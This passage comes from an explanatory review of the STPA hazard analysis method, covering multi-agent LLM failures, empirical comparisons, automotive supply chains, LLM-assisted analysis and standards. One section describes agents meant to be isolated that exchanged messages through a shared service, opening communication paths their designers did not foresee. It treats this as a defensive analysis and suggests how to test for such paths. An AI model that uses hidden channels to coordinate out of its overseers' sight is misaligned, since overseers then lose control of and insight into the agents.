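| One agent could not hand the task back to the main agent | Failed transfer of authority |
| Tasks repeated in a loop, and the agent that should combine the results never ran | Poor coordination, with no rule for when to stop |

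The remedies differ, as they do for drones and aircraft. A clearer message might correct the wrong domain, but a loop needs a limit on repetitions and a safe action for the agents to take when they reach that limit.

Having agents check one another's work does not remove the problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents that debate a question before giving a joint answer. Among the discussions that failed, 94.9% included a failure to recover from or correct an error, and 83.4% included a failure in reaching consensus or a decision. The first figure is partly expected, because a group that corrected its errors would usually not have failed. The second is more useful to an analyst because it points to the rule for combining answers as well as to the individual agents. For example, a majority vote selects a wrong answer when most of the agents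 repeat one agent's mistake.

### A communication path missing from the diagram

All these problems occur on paths that the designers intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared software service. METR, which evaluates AI systems, did not frame its investigation as an STPA, and no published STAMP analysis of the event seems to exist, so what follows is an interpretation.

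A control structure based on the intended design would show arrows to and from the shared service for each agent, but none between agents. An analyst who checked one agent at a time could find nothing wrong, because using the service was part of the design. But if one agent can leave something in the service that another can see, there is an information flow between them. With ten agents, one shared service creates 10 × 9 = 90 such one-way paths. The SUCCESS team similarly found that a control structure for the quarry did not directly reveal hazards from shared resources.

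The rules that Doshi and colleagues propose would not automatically close such a path. A program that checks each agent's tool calls would find only permitted requests to a permitted service. IFC could label everything in the service with the agent it came from and stop other agents from reading it, but someone would first have to recognise that agents can leave data there. Doshi and colleagues plan to extend their labels to cover the origin of data, which would help.

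An analyst can look for missing paths by listing, for every shared component, who can change it and who can observe those changes. The list has to include both intended messages and side effects, such as file names, records of past requests and response times. Asking what other information can influence an action, as McDermott and Folds do, serves the same purpose. The resulting constraint is that no agent may observe anything that another agent can change. Engineers can test this by having one agent leave a harmless marker in each shared component and checking whether another agent can find it.

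Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing the agents as "going rogue" because, he argues, this treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the event possible. STPA leads to a similar emphasis, because the analyst looks for the constraint that was missing or not enforced. The agents' behaviour still matters, since a path between them is harmless until one of them uses it. But in a worst-case analysis, the analyst has to assume that an agent will find any path that exists.

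## Evidence on what the method finds and costs

Researchers have compared the hazards STPA finds with those found by other methods, mostly in small studies. They have less often tested whether different analysts find the same hazards, and some of those tests used CAST, the companion method for analysing past accidents, instead of STPA. The only evidence on whether systems analysed with STPA have fewer accidents is one company's estimate, made in hindsight.

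### Does STPA find more?

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with fault trees, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older method found and many more, often involving software or no failure. They add that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA found its cause. Leveson's 2026 article is more cautious, since she reports very few scientific comparisons.

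Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran one at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students, most of them with little experience of safety analysis, into three teams of seven. Each team used each method once and analysed each system once, so a strong team could not help only one method:

| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
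|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Team C | Team B | Team A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Team B | Team A | Team C |
| TCAS (aircraft collision warnings) | Team A | Team C | Team B |

For each task, a team had two hours of training and two hours to derive safety requirements for the software. The table shows the average results.

| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
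| Share of all reported types of requirement | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both other methods but took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. On these averages, the STPA teams still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA teams and 45% more than the fault tree teams. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

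Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of the true items that someone finds. There was no list of all the true requirements, so they divided each team's count by the total from all three methods. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, but the sum would be higher if two methods had produced the same requirement and the total had counted it once. Either no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total counts duplicates separately. In the second case, the row shows only each method's share of the combined count.

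The second row shows that the STPA teams missed on average 30% of the types that at least one team reported, where a type is a category such as missing input, wrong output or missing feedback. The mean and spread imply that they covered 60%, 70% and 80% of the types in the three systems. This doesn't fit well with the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find, at least when beginners use it.

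The experiment produced only nine team results, three for each method. The counts include every requirement the teams reported, correct or not, and weight trivial and vital requirements equally. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also develop STPA-based methods, although they didn't tell the students which hypotheses they were testing.

Evidence for the extensions is more limited. An analysis using STPA-Teaming identified causal factors that an earlier analysis of the same system lacked. The drone trial of RL-STPA did not compare it with any other method.

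### Scoring an analysis against a benchmark

Later studies score each analysis against a benchmark, usually one that experts prepared. Suppose the benchmark lists 40 risks and an analyst lists 50, of which 30 match. The analyst has a hit rate of 75%, with ten misses and 20 false alarms. A method that simply generates more entries will tend to score more hits but will also raise more false alarms.

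In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared STPA with three other systems-based methods, including FRAM, on a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the best score on a measure combining both kinds of error. But each method had a single analyst, so STPA's results could reflect the analyst as much as the method.

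*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* reports a less favourable result. STPA again identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but its accuracy against the benchmark was weak to moderate, and the methods did not differ significantly. Neither study included fault trees or FMEA, so the two studies show how STPA compares with the methods most similar to it, but not with those it is meant to replace.

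A benchmark is itself the product of expert analysis, so it can miss risks. A finding scored as a false alarm may be a real risk that the experts overlooked, and a risk that nobody identified does not lower any method's score.

### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

The same study of risk assessment methods tested whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis. Their consistency was weak to moderate for all three methods, including STPA. Results probably vary more between different analysts.

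The best evidence on how well analysts agree concerns CAST. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 expert analysts spend 180 hours applying CAST and two other methods. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, though significantly higher for CAST. Hulme, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared the same three methods with an expert analysis and found that none reached satisfactory validity. STPA shares CAST's model of accidents but leaves more room for disagreement, because its analysts have to imagine what could happen, whereas CAST analysts already know what happened.

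In the drone-swarm wargame, the attacking team used STPA to identify a hazard that the defenders had missed. This suggests that low repeatability can be useful in practice, because if two teams find different things, a company that can afford a second team will learn more from it than from asking the first team to check its own work.

### Does it prevent accidents?

Mylius cites a pilot study that Google published in 2021, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Doing the analysis in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The study took encouragingly little work, but its estimate of the benefit is a judgement about what would have happened and assumes that someone would have acted on the findings. The benefit also concerns the reliability of an online service, not injuries.

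STPA's effect on accidents would be difficult to measure because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet averages four per decade. It would have two or fewer in about 24% of decades by chance, so a fall from four to two after the operator adopted STPA would be weak evidence that STPA helped. Researchers could pool many fleets, but operators that choose STPA may already take more care than those that don't. A more practical study would count the design changes that followed from each analysis, or the serious faults that testers found later.

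### When several companies build the system

An STPA team needs to know the whole control structure, and in the car industry often nobody outside the carmaker does. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, interviewed 14 safety experts from the Swedish industry, with an average of 15 years' experience in the field. Two of the three researchers work at Volvo Cars. The interviews tested whether STPA's prerequisites hold when a carmaker divides the work among suppliers:

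| What STPA requires | What the experts confirmed |
|---|---|
| Analysts can examine every part of the system | Carmakers and suppliers do not fully share technical details (12 of 14) |
| Analysts can identify the hazards | Suppliers of a subsystem do not receive the definition of the vehicle function it serves (12 of 14), and usually lack the full list of driving scenarios (8 of 14) |
| Analysts can draw the whole control structure | A supplier has information only about its own part (11 of 14) |

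Nouri and colleagues add two problems from the literature. STPA and the car industry's standards use different terms. What STPA calls a "system" is an "item" or vehicle function in ISO 26262, the standard for failures in a car's electronics. There is also no systematic link between the carmaker's analysis and the supplier's. Analysts following the handbook start with a few large boxes and gradually break them down, producing one detailed diagram that every party would have to see.

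Their example is a supplier of a camera system that detects objects. Only two of the eight elements in the full control structure belong to the supplier. They estimate that analysing all eight would take the supplier roughly four times the effort. The supplier would also have to guess how the other six work.

In one proposal, the carmaker first treats the automated driving system as a single box and analyses how it interacts with drivers, regulators and others. Each supplier then uses a variant called Sub-STPA, which starts from the safety requirements set by the level above rather than from losses. The supplier models only its own subsystem and treats everything outside it as the controlled process. It looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs) and loss scenarios as in standard STPA, and the results become requirements for the next level down. An engineer can then trace a detail of the camera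 software back to a hazard of the whole car.

The researchers explained both versions to the experts without saying which was their own. Eleven of the 14 recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier. They based this preference on a presentation of a hypothetical example, and the researchers have left a detailed case study for future work.

Sub-STPA also puts a heavy burden on the carmaker. Suppose one supplier's camera software sends "no object" both when the road is clear and when dirt covers the lens, and another supplier's software treats "no object" as a clear road. Both suppliers could meet their own requirements. Neither supplier's diagram would include the other's software, so only the carmaker could find the hazard, and only if it checked what "no object" means in each supplier's software.

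### Using language models to do the analysis

Much of STPA's cost is experts' time, and several groups have tried to reduce it with language models. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They wanted to make hazard analysis practical for developers of everyday software, who rarely have safety training. The model suggested 20 groups of people the app could affect, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Deriving the hazards from the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

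Some of the 50 hazards are useful, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, describe a missing remedy instead of a dangerous state. Fifty is also far above the handbook's rule of thumb of about seven to ten system-level hazards. The example shows that a model can produce material quickly, but people still have to decide how much of it is right.

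In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) measured errors in a narrower task. They gave four models 100 patents and had them list the sensors and actuators in each design. In the results below, recall is the share of real components that a model found, and precision is the share of its entries that were correct.

| Procedure | Recall | Precision |
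|---|---|---|
| One query | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Four different queries, with the answers combined | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four queries, then four rounds of checking | 81.4% | 73.8% |

Asking several times finds more components but adds many wrong entries. Checking removes most of the wrong entries but also some correct ones. Many of the errors are duplicates, because the same part may appear in a patent as "front radar" in one place and "obstacle detection sensor" in another.

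Even the last procedure misses nearly one component in five, and the loss grows in later steps. Chen and Fleming use a program to list possible UCAs by combining sensors, controllers and actuators. If the program has 81.4% of the sensors and 81.4% of the actuators, it covers only about 66% of the sensor-actuator pairs (0.814²). It raised the average number of cases per patent from about 4 to 111, but readers of a long list may not notice that a third of the pairs are missing. The study tests only how well models find components, so it doesn't show whether they can judge which actions are unsafe.

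Other measured results depend heavily on the test material. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, da Silva, Martins and colleagues (2025) trained a model to extract losses, hazards and constraints from descriptions of planned systems, and reported precision and recall of about 89%. However, language models had generated 99 of the 134 samples, so the score partly measures how well one model reproduces the style of others. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a test in which a model judged 75 hazard-loss pairs from the handbook, deciding whether the hazard could lead to the loss. For a radiation therapy machine, the model found every link the handbook lists but added too many false ones. Elsewhere it found links that the handbook's experts had apparently missed.

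The number of UCAs also depends on the language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compares five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the model must either fill it or give a reason why it does not apply. Even so, the average ranged from 45 UCAs per system with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. In repeat runs of four of the models, the number of UCAs usually varied by no more than 12%, though this doesn't show that the entries were the same or correct.

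Comparing the entries themselves is difficult. The tool first matched them by identifier, so it reported total disagreement between models that had only used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words found more matches, but still 43 to 61 percentage points fewer than matching by meaning. Researchers who measure agreement between human analysts also have to decide how similar two entries must be to count as a match.

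The forced slots prevent a model from silently skipping a type of UCA, but they can create a misleading record. One model returned eight incomplete answers, which the tool entered as "not applicable". The tool logs this, but an engineer who reads only the finished table could think someone had judged those eight actions harmless.

Giving the model written rules reduces some errors. The team wrote 20 requests meant to provoke faults such as invented citations and missing UCA types. Adding 21 rules to the model's instructions raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Because the requests were designed to provoke faults, the remaining 20% is not an error rate for ordinary use. For now, a model seems most useful for suggesting entries, with a person checking them against the design and searching separately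 for any that are missing.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that STPA depends on the analyst. Its proponents can reply that the control structure and the four UCA types guide the analyst, and that each result traces back to a loss, so a reviewer can see where the reasoning went wrong, but this helps only if someone does the review. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026), a presentation at MIT's annual STAMP workshop, describes a project that was not producing the expected results. Interviews and an audit of its diagrams, UCAs and scenarios found clear gaps and led to a recovery plan. The audit began partly by chance, because an influential person in the organisation knew STPA. Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, note that practical reviews and guidance are still hard to find.

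An analyst also cannot prove that an STPA is complete. The four UCA types and Thomas's context tables cover only the controllers and variables that someone has listed, and formal verification has the same limit. Neogi and colleagues describe STPA+, an extension from Iowa State University that looks for such omissions by checking for wrongly defined constraints, process models and controllers before verification starts. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Fault trees and FMEA have the same weakness, so it is a reason to be cautious about any result, but not to prefer the older methods.

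STPA's lack of probabilities causes more practical difficulty. US aviation rules require designers to limit how often equipment enters states that could lead to the loss of an aircraft, and STPA doesn't estimate how often that happens. Leveson argues convincingly against assigning failure rates to software, but parts that wear out, such as valves, do have failure rates, and their designers need to know them. Engineers can calculate rates for these parts and use STPA for the rest, as long as nobody treats the calculated figure as the risk of the whole system.

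Without probabilities, it is also harder to prioritize the many results. The general model of a drone fleet alone led to 130 loss scenarios, and a manager with money for ten changes has to choose which scenarios to address. Mylius notes that a team can apply STPA in stages, starting with the most serious losses, and benefit early. This is reasonable, but a team with limited time will leave some hazards unexamined and should record which ones.

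### Standards and regulators

Several standards now include STPA. According to Nouri and colleagues, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise in a car when nothing has failed, recommends STPA, as does the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. SAE J3187, published by the engineering body SAE in 2022, recommends practices for using STPA on safety-critical automotive systems. It advises engineers to use fault trees or FMEA for the more detailed levels of a design, and Sub-STPA is meant in part to change this. The auditors of the troubled project used a newer standard, SAE J3307:2025, which sets out the steps and expected outputs of an STPA for any industry.

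The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a joint effort by civil aviation authorities to learn STPA and evaluate its use in aviation safety, but two older SAE documents, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, remain a recognised way to show compliance with aviation rules on equipment failure. The nuclear industry has been trying out STPA since about 2011, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored an investigation to help its staff evaluate safety submissions based on the method.

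These documents make it easier for companies to use STPA and for reviewers to check that a team followed the steps, but they are not evidence that the steps prevent accidents. The US military adopted FMEA in 1974, but STPA's proponents do not accept FMEA's long use as proof that it finds software hazards.
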